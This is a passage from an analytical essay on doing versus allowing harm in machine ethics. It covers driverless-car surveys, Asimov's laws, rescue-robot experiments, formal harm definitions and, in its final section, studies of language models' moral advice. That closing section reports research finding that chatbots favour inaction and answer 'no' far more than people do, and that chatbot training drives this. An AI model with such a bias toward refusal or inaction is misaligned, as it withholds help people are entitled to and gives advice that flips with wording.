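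The number of people spared mattered far more than staying on course. The probability of being spared was 0.49 higher for young characters than for old ones, and numbers had a larger effect than age, so visitors must have spared the larger group about three-quarters of the time. If the effects of numbers and of staying on course simply add together, at least 71 per cent would have the car swerve to spare the larger group, and at least 77 per cent would have it stay on course if that spared the larger group. Awad and colleagues thought the preference for staying on course was too weak to matter much for policy. *A Study on Driverless-Car Ethics Offers a Troubling Look Into Our Values*, a press report, says the researchers were surprised that the preference was so weak, because the question is very important in philosophy and law.

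The result is less surprising given that the car itself threatens both groups, as in the swerve case. The constraint against doing harm therefore gives no clear reason to prefer staying on course. Someone who would never drive on in Rockslide could still answer all the questions about numbers as a utilitarian would, so the Moral Machine is poor evidence that people reject the distinction between doing and allowing harm.

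Its design probably also weakens any reluctance to act. Visitors must click on a picture either way, so making the car swerve takes no more effort than making it stay on course. Most of the dilemmas also give them something else to decide by, such as the victims' ages. The researchers later added some dilemmas with two similar groups but left them out of the main results. Awad and colleagues acknowledge in their supplement that including these would probably have increased the effect of staying on course.

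The visitors chose to take part, and about 70 per cent of them were men. Most were in their twenties or thirties and had been to college. When the researchers reweighted the American answers to match census data, the strongest preferences hardly changed, but reweighting cannot correct for whatever made people visit the site.

### Equal numbers and pavements

People are less willing to have a car swerve when swerving would kill as many people as it saves. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, report six online surveys of Americans. In one, 267 participants divided 100 points among different ways of programming a car. They gave many points to a car that would swerve into one pedestrian to save ten, but few to a car that would swerve into one pedestrian to save one other person. Participants thus seem to treat staying on course as a tie-breaker,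 much as in Kamm's trolley case with five people on each track.

Uncertainty may strengthen this preference. *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) describes an experiment by Meder and colleagues in which a car could stay in its lane and risk hitting a pedestrian, or swerve and risk hitting a bystander on the pavement. Participants preferred staying in the lane more than a simple comparison of the consequences would justify. When asked how likely a collision ahead would have to be before the car should swerve, some said it should never swerve.

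The bystander's place on the pavement could partly explain those answers, but another experiment suggests that pavements matter less than many philosophers think. In *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues, 2017), 189 people drove a car in virtual reality and chose which of two lanes to take. On an ordinary road, only 7 of them drove into six people rather than one. When the one person was on the pavement, most participants still spared the larger group. The pavement made a difference mainly when only two people were in the road.

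This counts against the view of Lawlor, and of Hübner and White, that most people want cars kept off the pavement. But the participants were driving the car themselves, not deciding how to program a fleet, and some said afterwards that it was moving too slowly to kill anyone. The participants also had no reason to think the people in the road were reckless, as those in Lawlor's Follow the Leader are. The experiment is closer to Freak Wind, in which nobody is at fault and Kauppinen's theory also supports saving the larger group.

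### When people can choose equal treatment

The Moral Machine did not let visitors answer that the car should ignore a difference between the two groups. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) tested whether this affected people's answers, using samples of 1,174 Americans and 1,178 Britons that roughly matched the two countries' populations. They asked about general policies, such as whether cars should kill men to save women or women to save men. About half the participants had to favor one group, and the rest could also choose to treat both groups equally.

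With two options, the answers closely matched those from the Moral Machine. For example, 87.7 per cent chose to save women. With the third option available, 97.9 per cent chose to treat men and women equally. Equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except the one about saving more people or fewer.

It was therefore also the most common answer when the choice was between killing by acting and killing by not acting. That answer cannot guide a car that has to do one or the other. Participants may have meant that the difference should not matter, or they may have picked the option that sounded fairest without thinking about what the car would do.

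Awad and colleagues made a similar criticism in a published reply, pointing out that the first two options mentioned killing and the third did not. They argued that the third option could just as accurately have said that the car should "indiscriminately kill" members of both groups, which would have made it much less attractive. In a second study with 843 Americans, Bigman and Gray had changed the third option to deciding whom to kill and whom to save without considering personal features. On half of the questions, the share choosing it was 16 to 27 percentage points lower than in the first study, though 92.6 per cent still wanted cars to ignore gender.

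The reply also included unpublished data from the Moral Machine. After finishing a session, visitors could move a slider to show how much each factor should matter, with the midpoint meaning not at all. Among 585,531 visitors, the midpoint was the most common position for avoiding intervention, but answers about the number of lives leaned strongly towards saving more. The two research teams disagreed about age, but both found that most people gave little or no weight to whether the car would kill by acting, and a great deal to how many people it would kill.

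In a third study, 89.9 per cent of 993 participants preferred a car that based its decisions only on features of the situation, such as the number of people at risk and whether the car would have to act, over one that also used age, gender and status. This preference agrees with German and European law, which forbid cars to weigh people by personal features. The result does not show how participants would weigh saving more people against not acting, because the car they preferred took both into account.

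### Does equality mean inaction?

Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that people want impartiality, in the sense that personal characteristics have no influence on the decision. When a car must hit one of two people, impartiality alone doesn't determine which one, so designers need a further rule. The car could stay on course, choose at random, or alternate between staying and swerving. These rules are all impartial, but they can give people unequal chances of survival. If the car always stays on course, the person ahead has no chance, whereas a random choice gives both people the same chance.

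Paulo and colleagues asked 102 people about a car with faulty brakes that had to kill either a man or a woman, a child or an elderly person, or a doctor or a homeless person. In each question, participants could choose which person the car would kill or choose one of three impartial rules, with only that rule on offer: inaction, a random choice, or alternation. Every participant saw all nine combinations of victims and rule. They chose inaction 76 per cent of the time it was offered, a random choice 67 per cent of the time, and alternation 61 per cent of the time.

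Since a random choice is just as impartial as inaction, the nine-point gap suggests that inaction has some appeal beyond impartiality, but participants never had to choose between the two. The sample was small, and the type of victim made a bigger difference than the rule did. Participants chose an impartial rule 90 per cent of the time for gender and 74 per cent for status, but only 41 per cent for age. In Bigman and Gray's two studies, 77 and 61 per cent had wanted cars to treat the young and old equally. People may favour equal treatment in principle more than any particular way of achieving it.

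Paulo and colleagues think inaction is attractive because it doesn't involve deliberately deciding to kill someone. Bigman and Gray's earlier paper, *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, fits this explanation. Its nine studies found that people did not want machines to make moral decisions about driving, law, medicine or war, partly because machines lack a complete mind. Somebody still has to decide to program a car to always brake in its lane, even if the car doesn't seem to be making a moral decision. If its brakes fail, the car will kill the people it hits.

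All of these dilemmas had one life on each side, so they are no evidence that people would want a car to stay on course and kill five. If the larger group is equally likely to be ahead of the car or to one side, a car that always stays on course kills five people half the time and one person the other half, an average of three. A car that chooses at random also kills three on average, while one that always spares the larger group kills one. Paulo and colleagues accept that a rule can be impartial and still count lives. In their example, a car will kill a mother and child if it stays on course, only the child if it swerves one way, and only the mother if it swerves the other way. They suggest that the car could first rule out killing both and then choose at random between the two swerves.

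### Blaming robots for standing by

Other research compares robots with people in the same situation. *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) reports two online experiments with 316 participants, based on a version of the trolley problem in which a person or a robot could either sacrifice one person to save four or do nothing. Participants expected the sacrifice more from the robot than from the human, and blamed the robot more than the human for doing nothing. They generally thought the human was permitted to make the sacrifice, but blamed the human more for making it than for doing nothing.

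Three further studies by Malle and Scheutz, in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About*, found more evidence that people blame robots more for inaction than for action, and do the reverse for humans. In Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz's *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (2021), participants in the United States and Japan differed somewhat in how much they treated robots as moral agents, but both groups blamed robots more for failing to intervene.

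The evidence is not entirely consistent. In some comparisons, people blamed a robot about equally whichever option it chose, and no more than they blamed a human. The asymmetry may be clearer when researchers ask how wrong a choice was than when they ask how much blame the agent deserves.

One explanation is that people are more consequentialist about machines. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) cites more than 80 randomised experiments that led researchers to conclude that people judge machines mainly by outcomes and humans more by intentions. If that is the whole explanation, people should also want a robot to drive on in Rockslide.

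But the asymmetry may have another explanation that is compatible with a constraint against doing harm. Most people think a bystander may turn the trolley but need not. A robot, like Woollard's empty car, cannot be excused on the grounds that intervening is too much to ask of it, so if turning the trolley is permissible, perhaps the robot ought to turn it. The same reasoning would not allow a robot to run over the person in Rockslide, whose claim not to be killed is no weaker when the agent is a robot.

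Testing the robot version of Rockslide alongside the trolley case could separate the two explanations. If people judge robots only by outcomes, they would blame a robot as much for stopping in Rockslide as for leaving the trolley alone. If they think robots have fewer excuses for not acting, they would blame it only for leaving the trolley alone.

Research on rescues counts against the simplest version of the consequentialist explanation. *Innocence over utilitarianism* reports eight experiments, with 3,752 participants in total, in which a robot or a human had to choose whom to rescue after an accident, with no option to do nothing. In the first experiment, people judged a robot more favourably for rescuing one innocent victim than for rescuing two people who had caused the accident. This roughly fits Kauppinen's theory of liability. Nobody has to kill anyone in these cases, so they provide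 little evidence about the constraint, but they show that people don't always want robots to save the greater number.

### Moral advice from machines

People's answers may also change as they ask machines for advice. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), Venerina, Koch and colleagues gave 165 people in Russia eighteen dilemmas, most of them about harming one person to save several. In one that is very close to Rockslide, a driver is taking five critically ill people to hospital on a narrow mountain road, with a long cord trailing from the car door. If he drives on, the cord will knock a climber off the rocks beside the road. If he waits for the climber to reach safety, the five will die.

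One group of participants answered alone, as a control. Each participant in a second group first heard several actors give scripted answers. The other two groups heard what they thought was an AI system, but was actually a set of recordings played by an experimenter. It gave reasons for its answers to one group and only the answers to the other. On the researchers' measure, people followed the supposed AI about as much as they followed the actors when it gave reasons, and less when it didn't.

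The design supports little more than a tentative conclusion. Each group had only about 40 people, and the measure of conformity is confusing. It treats answers close to a baseline from the control group as signs of conformity, although the scripted answers were supposed to contradict the control group's. The paper describes the scripted answers as deontological in one place, yet later concludes that the AI's reasons made people more utilitarian. It is therefore unclear whether the advice made people more or less willing to kill one person to save five.

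Participants answered aloud and wrote down their answers privately. Among those who heard other people, 56 per cent of the spoken answers differed markedly from the written ones, compared with 2.6 per cent among those who heard an AI giving reasons. People seem to have gone along with the group in public while keeping their own opinions. Those who heard the AI mostly stood by their spoken answers in private, whether or not its reasons had influenced them. Venerina and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Krügel and colleagues, in which people tended to follow ChatGPT's moral advice and underestimated how much it had influenced them.

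If such effects are real, surveys could become a less independent guide to how machines should behave, because a company might train a model on popular answers and the model's advice might then make those answers more popular.

### What public opinion can justify

One proposal would let people's answers decide what a machine does. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) describes a program trained on about 18 million comparisons by 1.3 million users of the Moral Machine. The program learns a model of each person's preferences, combines these into a single model, and uses that to choose an option in dilemmas nobody has voted on. Its designers, some of whom also worked on the Moral Machine, meant it for cases where people cannot agree on the correct moral principles.

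Awad and colleagues argued more modestly in their original paper that policymakers should know about public preferences but don't have to follow them. In particular, they thought it important that the public would strongly support programming cars to sacrifice the few for the many, since Germany's Ethics Commission had left that possibility open. Scheutz and Malle similarly suggest that their comparisons of humans and robots can inform the moral and legal requirements for robots that may have to take or save lives.

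One practical reason to take public opinion seriously is that people who dislike a car's rules may refuse to buy it, and some of them may die in crashes that it would have avoided. In one of Bonnefon and colleagues' surveys, participants rated how likely they were to consider buying a self-driving car, on a scale from 0 to 100. The median was 59 without regulation, but 21 if the government required cars to minimise deaths even if that meant sacrificing their passengers. Participants were guessing about cars that nobody could yet buy, and Bonnefon and colleagues warned that attitudes might change. Still, a rule that saves a few lives in rare dilemmas could lead to many more deaths if it keeps safer cars off the road.

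The same surveys show that "what people want" can be ambiguous. In another, 76 per cent of participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. But participants generally preferred to buy cars that would protect them, and were reluctant to have the law require the sacrifice. A designer who wanted to follow public opinion would have to choose between people's moral judgements, the laws they would support and the cars they would buy.

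A deeper objection is that none of these surveys settles what is permissible. LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, argues that using them to test whether a machine acts ethically confuses moral facts with facts about opinion. A picture of a cat in an image-recognition test has a correct label, but a moral dilemma may have no agreed answer. A high score would therefore show only that the machine's choices resemble the average respondent's, which could themselves be wrong.

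Bigman and Gray illustrate the danger with an imagined Moral Machine that makes people choose between black and white victims. The combined answers might reveal a racial bias, but that would not mean people wanted racist cars. Similarly, visitors to the real Moral Machine tended to spare high-status characters, but when they could set a slider, they most often gave status no weight. Their choices may have reflected a prejudice they would not endorse as a rule.

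Majority opinion is an especially poor basis for breaking the constraint against doing harm, because the constraint is supposed to protect people even when others would gain from harming them. If the six people in Rockslide voted out of self-interest, five would vote for the driver to drive on and one would vote for the driver to stop. A vote by millions of strangers would be less selfish, but it would still let other people decide whether the right of the person on the road counts.

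A defender of surveys can fairly reply that philosophers rely on opinion too, since much of the case for the constraint rests on the common verdicts about Transplant and Rescue II. Surveys can show whether a verdict is common, and whether it depends on wording or on who is asking. But philosophers also look for a principle that explains the verdicts and test it on other cases, which sometimes leads them to reject a popular verdict, as Thomson did with the bystander. An average of people's answers cannot supply or test such a principle, because it contains no reasons.

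Public opinion should carry more weight when several rules are permissible and people mainly need to know which one applies. If a car's brakes fail and it must hit one of two people who are both crossing lawfully, neither seems to have a stronger claim to be spared. Staying on course and choosing at random are both defensible, so the popularity of staying on course is a legitimate reason to adopt it, especially since it also makes the car easier to predict.

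## Rescue robots with rules about harming and allowing harm

Cars mostly endanger people by their own motion, whereas a rescue robot usually responds to a danger it did not create, such as a fire or a river. Its designers therefore have to decide how its duty to help relates to its duty not to injure anyone. Some researchers have built small robots and simulations that follow explicit rules about this. Others have tried to define harm precisely enough for a computer to check whether a machine has done any.

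### Asimov's First Law

The best-known rule of this kind is the First Law of Robotics from Isaac Asimov's fiction, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or to let one come to harm "through inaction". The Second Law requires robots to obey people unless that would break the First, and the Third requires robots to protect themselves unless that would break the First or Second.

A robot at the wheel in Rockslide breaks the First Law whatever it does. If it drives on, it injures the person on the road, and if it stops, it lets the five come to harm through inaction. The law does not rank its two clauses. A human order can't settle the matter either, because the Second Law does not cover orders that conflict with the First, and both an order to stop and an order to drive on would conflict with it.

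Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, treats the stories as tests of a design and concludes that such robots would need some way to recognise deadlocks and choose anyway. Asimov's later stories suggest several ways to choose. In one, robots "go by numbers", because judging what each person is worth would take too long. In another, active harm generally outweighs passive harm, "all things being reasonably equal", and a robot with two equally bad options picks one at random and sticks to it. Both rules would probably have the robot drive on in Rockslide. The second favours passivity only when the harms are reasonably equal, and five deaths and one death are not. It therefore gives active harm only a little extra weight, far less than the factor of five that would make the robot stop.

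A simpler repair is to delete the clause about inaction. In "Little Lost Robot", a story in Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950), people at a research station are sometimes exposed to brief, fairly harmless doses of radiation while they work, and robots keep rushing in to rescue them. The station therefore acquires some robots whose First Law only forbids injuring people. Such a robot would stop in Rockslide, as most deontologists think it should.

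Susan Calvin, the story's robot psychologist, finds a loophole. A modified robot could drop a heavy weight above someone without breaking the law, because it would know that it was fast enough to catch the weight in time. Once the weight was falling, gravity would be "the active medium", and the robot could let it land by doing nothing.

The loophole exists only if the robot judges each moment separately. On Foot's account, a robot that drops a weight and lets it land has started the fatal sequence, so it does harm. A rule applied to the whole sequence would forbid this, but it would still let the robot stand by while someone drowned within easy reach, which is a worse fault. It seems better to keep the duty to help but rank it lower, so that a robot may not injure anyone and must prevent harm whenever it can do so without injuring anyone. Under this version, the robot stops in Rockslide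 and drives on if the road is clear. The rule gives no guidance in the swerve case, where the car injures somebody either way.

### Keeping others out of a hole

To follow a rule about inaction, a robot must predict what will happen to people if it does nothing and whether it could help. Winfield, Blum and Liu built a robot that does this, described in *Towards an Ethical Robot* (2014). It uses a "consequence engine", which simulates the robot's possible next actions and scores the results.

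In their illustration, a robot and a person are both heading for a hole. The engine scores the danger to each from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal). If the robot stands still, it scores 0 but the person falls in and scores 10. If it turns right, it bumps into her before she reaches the hole, and both score 4. The robot looks after its own safety if nothing it does would change the person's score. Otherwise it takes the action that leaves her in the least danger, so here it turns right.

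Winfield and colleagues used small wheeled robots in an arena of 2.2 by 1.8 metres, with a virtual hole 60 centimetres square. One robot, A, had the consequence engine and the hole's location. Robots standing in for people had neither and drove straight at the hole. Twice a second, a laptop linked to A simulated about 30 possible moves, looking ten seconds ahead. On its own, A always avoided the hole. When one other robot was in danger, A saved it every time by getting in its way, which made the other robot turn aside.

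A did much worse when two robots headed for the hole at about the same time. Winfield (2014), in a blog post also called *Towards an Ethical Robot*, gives the results of 33 runs:

| Robots saved | Runs |
|---|---|
| Both | 3 |
| One | 16 |
| Neither | 14 |

A had time to save one robot in the 14 failures. But it reconsidered its options every half second, with no memory of what it had been doing, and often turned back and forth between the two robots until it was too late to save either. It saved 22 of the 66 robots. If it had picked one at random and stuck to it, as Asimov's later robots do, it should have saved at least 33.

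Winfield and colleagues left out a rule for breaking ties because they thought ethicists, not engineers, should choose it. Leaving such decisions to ethicists is generally reasonable, but hardly any ethical theory would object to an arbitrary choice here, since the alternative was often to save nobody.

These experiments do not test the constraint against doing harm. With two robots in danger, A only had to choose which one to help, much like the driver in Foot's Rescue I. A did push robots off course, but to protect them. Applying its rule to Rockslide would require combining several people's scores. If the robot adds the scores, driving on gets 10 and stopping gets 50, so it drives on. If it counts only the worst score, the options tie at 10. Neither method accounts for whether the robot caused the danger. Winfield and colleagues note that their rule resembles the First Law, but they do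 not claim that an ethicist would call the robot ethical.

Later versions share this limitation. The survey *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020) describes two papers that built on the experiment, including one by Vanderelst and Winfield in which one robot must keep another away from a dangerous destination. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) discusses a similar case and treats the First Law as ranking tasks by how far they keep the human from danger. Engineers can use this ranking to check whether a robot's software picks the right task, but it cannot represent the difference between pushing someone towards a hole and failing to pull them back.

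### The bridge case

Some more recent work does give robots separate rules about harming and helping. In *Acting for the Right Reasons*, Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024) propose adding such rules to reinforcement learning, which trains software by rewarding it for good results. In their simulated example, an agent has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge from the north shore to the south as fast as possible. People wander about and sometimes fall into the water, where they drown unless the agent pulls them out in time. If the agent moves onto a square of the bridge where someone is standing, it pushes that person into the water.

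The agent has a duty to interrupt its delivery to save a drowning person and a duty to wait at the bridge while someone else is crossing. These duties conflict if someone is drowning and another person on the bridge blocks the way. This case is close to Rockslide, except that the agent would harm one person to save one rather than five, and it may have time to rescue the person it pushed into the water.

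Baum and colleagues represent reasons as default rules, using a logic developed by the philosopher John Horty. A default rule links a fact to an obligation that holds unless something defeats it. The agent has two:

- If someone is on the bridge, wait.
- If someone is drowning, rescue them.

The robot may also have a ranking of these rules. At each step, it goes through four stages to work out what it is allowed to do. First it finds the rules whose conditions are met. For each of these rules, it lists the moves that could begin to fulfil the obligation. If no move appears on every list, it records that the obligations are incompatible.

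The agent then looks for a consistent set of rules. A rule belongs in the set if its condition is met, it does not conflict with the rest of the set, and no higher-ranked rule whose condition is met contradicts it. Finally, the agent discards every move that conflicts with an obligation in the set. Programmers call this kind of filter a shield. The agent chooses among the remaining moves as its training has taught it to.

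In the dilemma, the only move that starts the rescue is south, onto the bridge. The rule about waiting allows every move except that one. If the agent ranks the rescue rule higher, that rule defeats the rule about waiting, and the agent must go south. If the agent has no ranking, either rule can hold without the other, so it picks one at random.

In the published algorithm, the agent chooses again at every step. Suppose it stands next to the person on the bridge for four steps and has no ranking. The chance that it chooses to wait every time is (1/2)⁴, or 1 in 16, so the chance that it pushes the person in is 15 in 16. To give both people an equal chance, a designer would have to make the agent keep its first choice, which would also have prevented the dithering in Winfield's experiments.

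The agent learns how to rank its rules from a "moral judge", who could be a human observer. If the agent waits while someone drowns, the judge can say that it should have rescued that person because they were drowning. The agent adds this rule if it lacks it, and ranks it above every rule it acted on. One correction is therefore enough to make it push people off the bridge in all similar cases. A judge who thought like Foot could reverse this ranking by correcting an agent that had pushed someone. But if both judges corrected the same agent, each rule would outrank the other, which the logic does not allow. Baum and colleagues leave inconsistent feedback to future research.

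Their paper contains no experiments, but *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) describes a working prototype. In initial tests, the agent learned rules from feedback and acted on the obligations it derived from them, though the tests also showed limitations. The prototype treats the duty not to push people as a constraint, which a shield can enforce by blocking moves, and the duty to rescue people as a task, for which the agent needs separate training. This resembles the distinction between negative and positive duties, but does not determine which duty takes priority.

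In the examples, rescue takes priority. Dargasz writes that an agent that pushes someone off the bridge on this basis is arguably reasoning soundly, which makes its conduct morally justifiable. That is hard to accept as a general rule, because the rules do not distinguish between cases where the agent has time to save only one person and cases where it can pull both out. If it can save only one, pushing somebody in replaces one death with another. Even a consequentialist would see no gain in that, and Foot would say the agent had killed someone. If it can save both, the ranking is much easier to defend, because the agent imposes a brief danger on one person to save another's life.

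They do not count people either. The rule about drowning applies in the same way to one person as to five, so an agent that had learned to put rescue first would push five people off the bridge, one after another, to save one. A moderate deontologist could avoid this by adding a third rule and ranking all three as follows, from weakest to strongest:

1. If someone is drowning, rescue them.
2. If someone is on the bridge, wait.
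3. If at least a thousand people are drowning, rescue them.

With this ranking, the agent would wait in a version of Rockslide but not in a catastrophe. However, the judge would have to choose the reasons for each correction carefully. If the judge corrected the agent for letting a thousand people drown, but gave only the reason that a person was drowning, the agent would learn to push people off the bridge to save one life.

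### Running Rockslide through formal principles

Programmers can give an agent a moral principle in a form that a computer can check, instead of letting it learn its priorities. *Principles for Macro Ethics of Sociotechnical Systems* (Woodgate and Ajmeri, 2022) surveys such attempts. It lists a 2019 paper by Felix Lindner and colleagues under several principles, including utilitarianism, "do no harm" and double effect, and a 2017 paper by Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu and Selmer Bringsjord under double effect. Lindner and colleagues also formalised a weaker principle, "do no instrumental harm", which forbids only harm that serves as a means to the agent's goal.

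Whether "do no harm" makes the vehicle stop in Rockslide depends on how the programmer describes the case, though the rule seems bound to do so. A natural test is whether a harm would still have happened if the robot had left out some of its actions. Suppose the vehicle has paused in front of the person and will stay there unless the robot drives it forward. Without that action the person would live, so driving forward is forbidden. Staying put involves no action, so the test does not count the deaths of the five against the robot.

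Suppose instead that the vehicle is already moving and will keep going unless the robot brakes. Braking is then the only action, and without it the person on the road would die and the five would live. The same test therefore counts the five deaths as harm done by braking, but does not count running the person over as doing harm. Quinn's Rescue III has the same structure, since the agent on the train kills someone by not braking. A programmer can correct the test by treating the vehicle's continued motion as something the robot does at every moment, or by making stopping the default action. Either way, the programmer must already know what counts as doing harm for the test to detect it.

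The rule "do no instrumental harm" does not have this problem, but it permits driving on. One can check whether a harm is a means by imagining the same events without it. If the person somehow survived being run over, the vehicle would still reach the five, so the death is not a means to the rescue. In Transplant, by contrast, the surgeon needs the victim's organs, so the rule forbids the operation.

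The version of double effect that Govindarajulu and Bringsjord automated adds conditions. The action must not be forbidden in itself, its good effects must exceed its bad ones by more than a set amount, and the agent must intend a good effect and no bad one. As before, the harm must not be a means. Their logic can test for intention because it can represent what an agent believes and intends. In Rockslide, the robot intends only to reach the five, and driving on saves five people and kills one, a net gain of four lives. The principle therefore permits driving on, unless the programmer has listed running people over as forbidden in itself or set the required amount at four lives or more.

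Raising the required amount is a poor solution because any amount high enough to stop the vehicle would also forbid Thomson's bystander from turning the trolley. The bystander also saves five people and kills one as a side effect. Only the condition that the act is not forbidden in itself can distinguish the two cases, and a programmer who used it that way would be adding to double effect a constraint against doing harm.

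The verdict can also depend on how finely the model divides events. If the model contains one fact for "the vehicle drives over the person" and another for "the person dies", the death is a side effect. If a single fact covers both, the harm becomes a means of reaching the five, and both double effect and "do no instrumental harm" forbid it. Philosophers disagree about whether these are two events, but a programmer could unintentionally build in an answer when choosing the variables.

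The table assumes that the model keeps the two facts separate and that the set amount for double effect is less than four lives.

| Rule | Driving on in Rockslide | Taking the organs in Transplant |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov's First Law | Forbidden, but so is stopping | Forbidden, but so is refusing |
| First Law without the clause about inaction | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Do no harm | Forbidden if stopping is the default action | Forbidden |
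| Do no instrumental harm | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Double effect | Permitted, unless running someone over is forbidden in itself | Forbidden |
| Utilitarianism | Required | Required |

Rockslide is a better test for a rescue robot than Transplant, because the people the robot endangers will usually be in its way rather than useful to it. A designer who tested the principles of "do no harm" and double effect only on Transplant might think they were interchangeable.

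### A causal definition of harm

All of these rules need some account of when a machine has harmed someone. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, offer a general definition. It uses a causal model, which is a set of variables with equations that describe how each depends on others. Each outcome has a utility for the person concerned, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. There is also a default utility, *d*, against which to compare what actually happened. An event harms a person if it meets two conditions:

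- The actual outcome is worse for the person than the default, so that *u*(actual outcome) < *d*.
- The event, rather than some alternative to it, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

The second condition can be met even if the person would have been no better off without the event. Beckers and colleagues describe a military drone that bombs a refugee camp by mistake, just before rebels would have killed everyone there. The refugees would have died anyway, yet the drone clearly harmed them. The definition counts this as harm because it allows some facts to be held fixed while the event is changed. If we hold fixed the fact that the rebels did not kill the refugees, the refugees would have lived without the bombing, so the bomb caused their deaths. By the same reasoning, shooting down a hijacked airliner would harm its passengers, even if they had only minutes to live.

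The first condition distinguishes harming someone from failing to benefit them. In one of the paper's examples, Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin is worse off than he could have been, but he had no reason to expect the clubs. The default is therefore that he doesn't get them, and Batman does him no harm. If Batman had given him clubs every season for years, the default might be different. A diner who leaves no tip might harm a waiter in the United States, but not in a European country where waiters don't expect tips. The causal structure is the same in each case, and only the default changes.

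In Rockslide, let survival have a utility of 1 and death a utility of 0. The person on the road was safe until the vehicle arrived, so their default is presumably 1. Driving on harms them because it causes their death, which is worse than their default. For each of the five, stopping also meets the second condition, because they would have lived if the vehicle had driven on. Whether stopping harms them therefore depends on their default, *d*. It harms them if *d* is 1 but not if *d* is 0, because an outcome of 0 is then no worse than the default.

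Beckers and colleagues do not give a method for choosing defaults, and they see this flexibility as an advantage because it shows exactly where people disagree. But when they discuss a patient with an incurable disease, they say that the default for everybody is to be alive and healthy. If that applies to the five, stopping harms all of them. A robot with a rule against causing harm would then be unable to do anything in Rockslide, just like a robot that follows Asimov's First Law.

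A deontologist can avoid this by setting the default for the five at 0, on the grounds that they have no claim to a rescue that requires killing someone. That seems right, but if the road were clear, the five would have a claim to be rescued, and a robot that stopped for no reason would arguably harm them. Their default therefore depends on whether someone is on the road, because the robot may not kill that person. With this default, the definition already assumes the constraint against doing harm, so it cannot be used to justify that constraint.

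It does give the expected result in the swerve case. All six people would be safe if the car were not there, so each has a default of 1, and the car harms somebody whichever way it goes. It would also count hacking into an ambulance and stopping it on a clear road as harming the patients, because they could expect the ambulance to reach them.

Beckers and colleagues also distinguish harm from strict harm. Suppose a self-driving car comes upon a stationary car on a motorway, too late for its passenger, Bob, to take over. It steers into the safety fence and injures him slightly, whereas hitting the stationary car would have injured him badly. The utilities are 0.5 for hitting the fence, 0 for hitting the stationary car, and 1 for no injury, which is also the default. Hitting the fence harmed Bob, because he would have been unhurt if the car had hit neither. But it did not strictly harm him,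 because an act is strictly harmful only if what would really have happened otherwise is no worse for the person, and Bob's car would otherwise have hit the stationary car. The manufacturer can therefore say that the harm was justified.

Bob disagrees, because he thinks he could have swerved safely around the obstacle if the car had alerted him. If the model includes that option, and he is right about his driving, the car did strictly harm him. So the verdict depends on which options the modeller includes as well as on the default. The same applies to the robots in Winfield's experiments. Bumping into someone to keep her out of a hole is not strict harm if the only alternative is to let her fall, but it may be if the robot could have shouted.

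Jonathan Richens, Rory Beard and Dan Thompson instead define harm by comparing what the agent did with a default action, not a default utility. In the simpler form of their definition, an action harms someone if that person would have been better off under the default action. If the default is to stop, stopping in Rockslide harms nobody and driving on harms the person on the road, which is the usual verdict. But under this definition, an agent that takes the default action can never do harm. Beckers and colleagues object that if a doctor follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug that causes a rare and terrible reaction, the doctor has harmed the patient, even if prescribing the drug was the default.

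This matters for machines because engineers use the word "default" for whatever a system does when it doesn't intervene. By design, Uber's test car in Tempe carried on for a second before it could brake hard. If carrying on were also the default for measuring harm, that delay could not count as harming the woman the car hit, no matter how much braking earlier might have helped her. The default for judging a machine therefore has to come from what people can reasonably expect of it, not from its own settings.

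## Language models that must choose between acting and refusing

A language model is a program, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that learns from large amounts of text to write replies. Many can also run software and carry out tasks on their own. A model's default action is usually to refuse a request, or to leave alone what nobody asked it to change. Refusing resembles stopping in Rockslide, because the model normally did not create the danger and refusing leaves the danger unchanged. Often, though, another person must act on the model's reply before any harm occurs. If a driver on the mountain road asks a model for advice and follows its recommendation to drive on, the driver does the killing with the model's help.

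### Do models prefer to do nothing?

In 2022, Kathleen Fraser and colleagues gave moral questionnaires to Delphi, a model trained on people's moral judgements. Its answers mostly matched the principles of the groups who had supplied those judgements. Later chatbots differ from people more systematically.

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared people with four models: GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. In their first study, the models and 285 Americans answered 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to blow the whistle on wrongdoing, and 9 problems in which self-interest conflicted with the common good. In the dilemmas, the models endorsed inaction more often than people did. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, adds that the models did so whether or not acting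 would have broken a moral rule.

A constraint against doing harm supports inaction only when acting would harm someone. If a model also favours inaction when no rule forbids acting, something else must explain this, and omission bias is the obvious candidate.

In dilemmas about altruism rather than killing, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether it meant acting or doing nothing, according to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*. The models also chose it about half the time when it meant acting, but 99.25 per cent of the time when it meant doing nothing.

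Two more studies, with 474 and 491 people, found a second bias in most of the models, which tended to answer "no" however the researchers worded the question. Rewording a question could therefore reverse the advice. On everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit, switching between opposite wordings shifted people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average, and the models' by 9.8 to 33.7 points.

Cheung and colleagues then compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version trained as a chatbot showed both biases, but the version without this training and a version trained on data from psychology experiments did not. This suggests that the biases come from chatbot training, though the comparison covers only one family of models. Developers often train chatbots by having people rate replies. Someone who rates one reply at a time cannot tell that the model would have given the opposite advice if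 the question had been worded differently.

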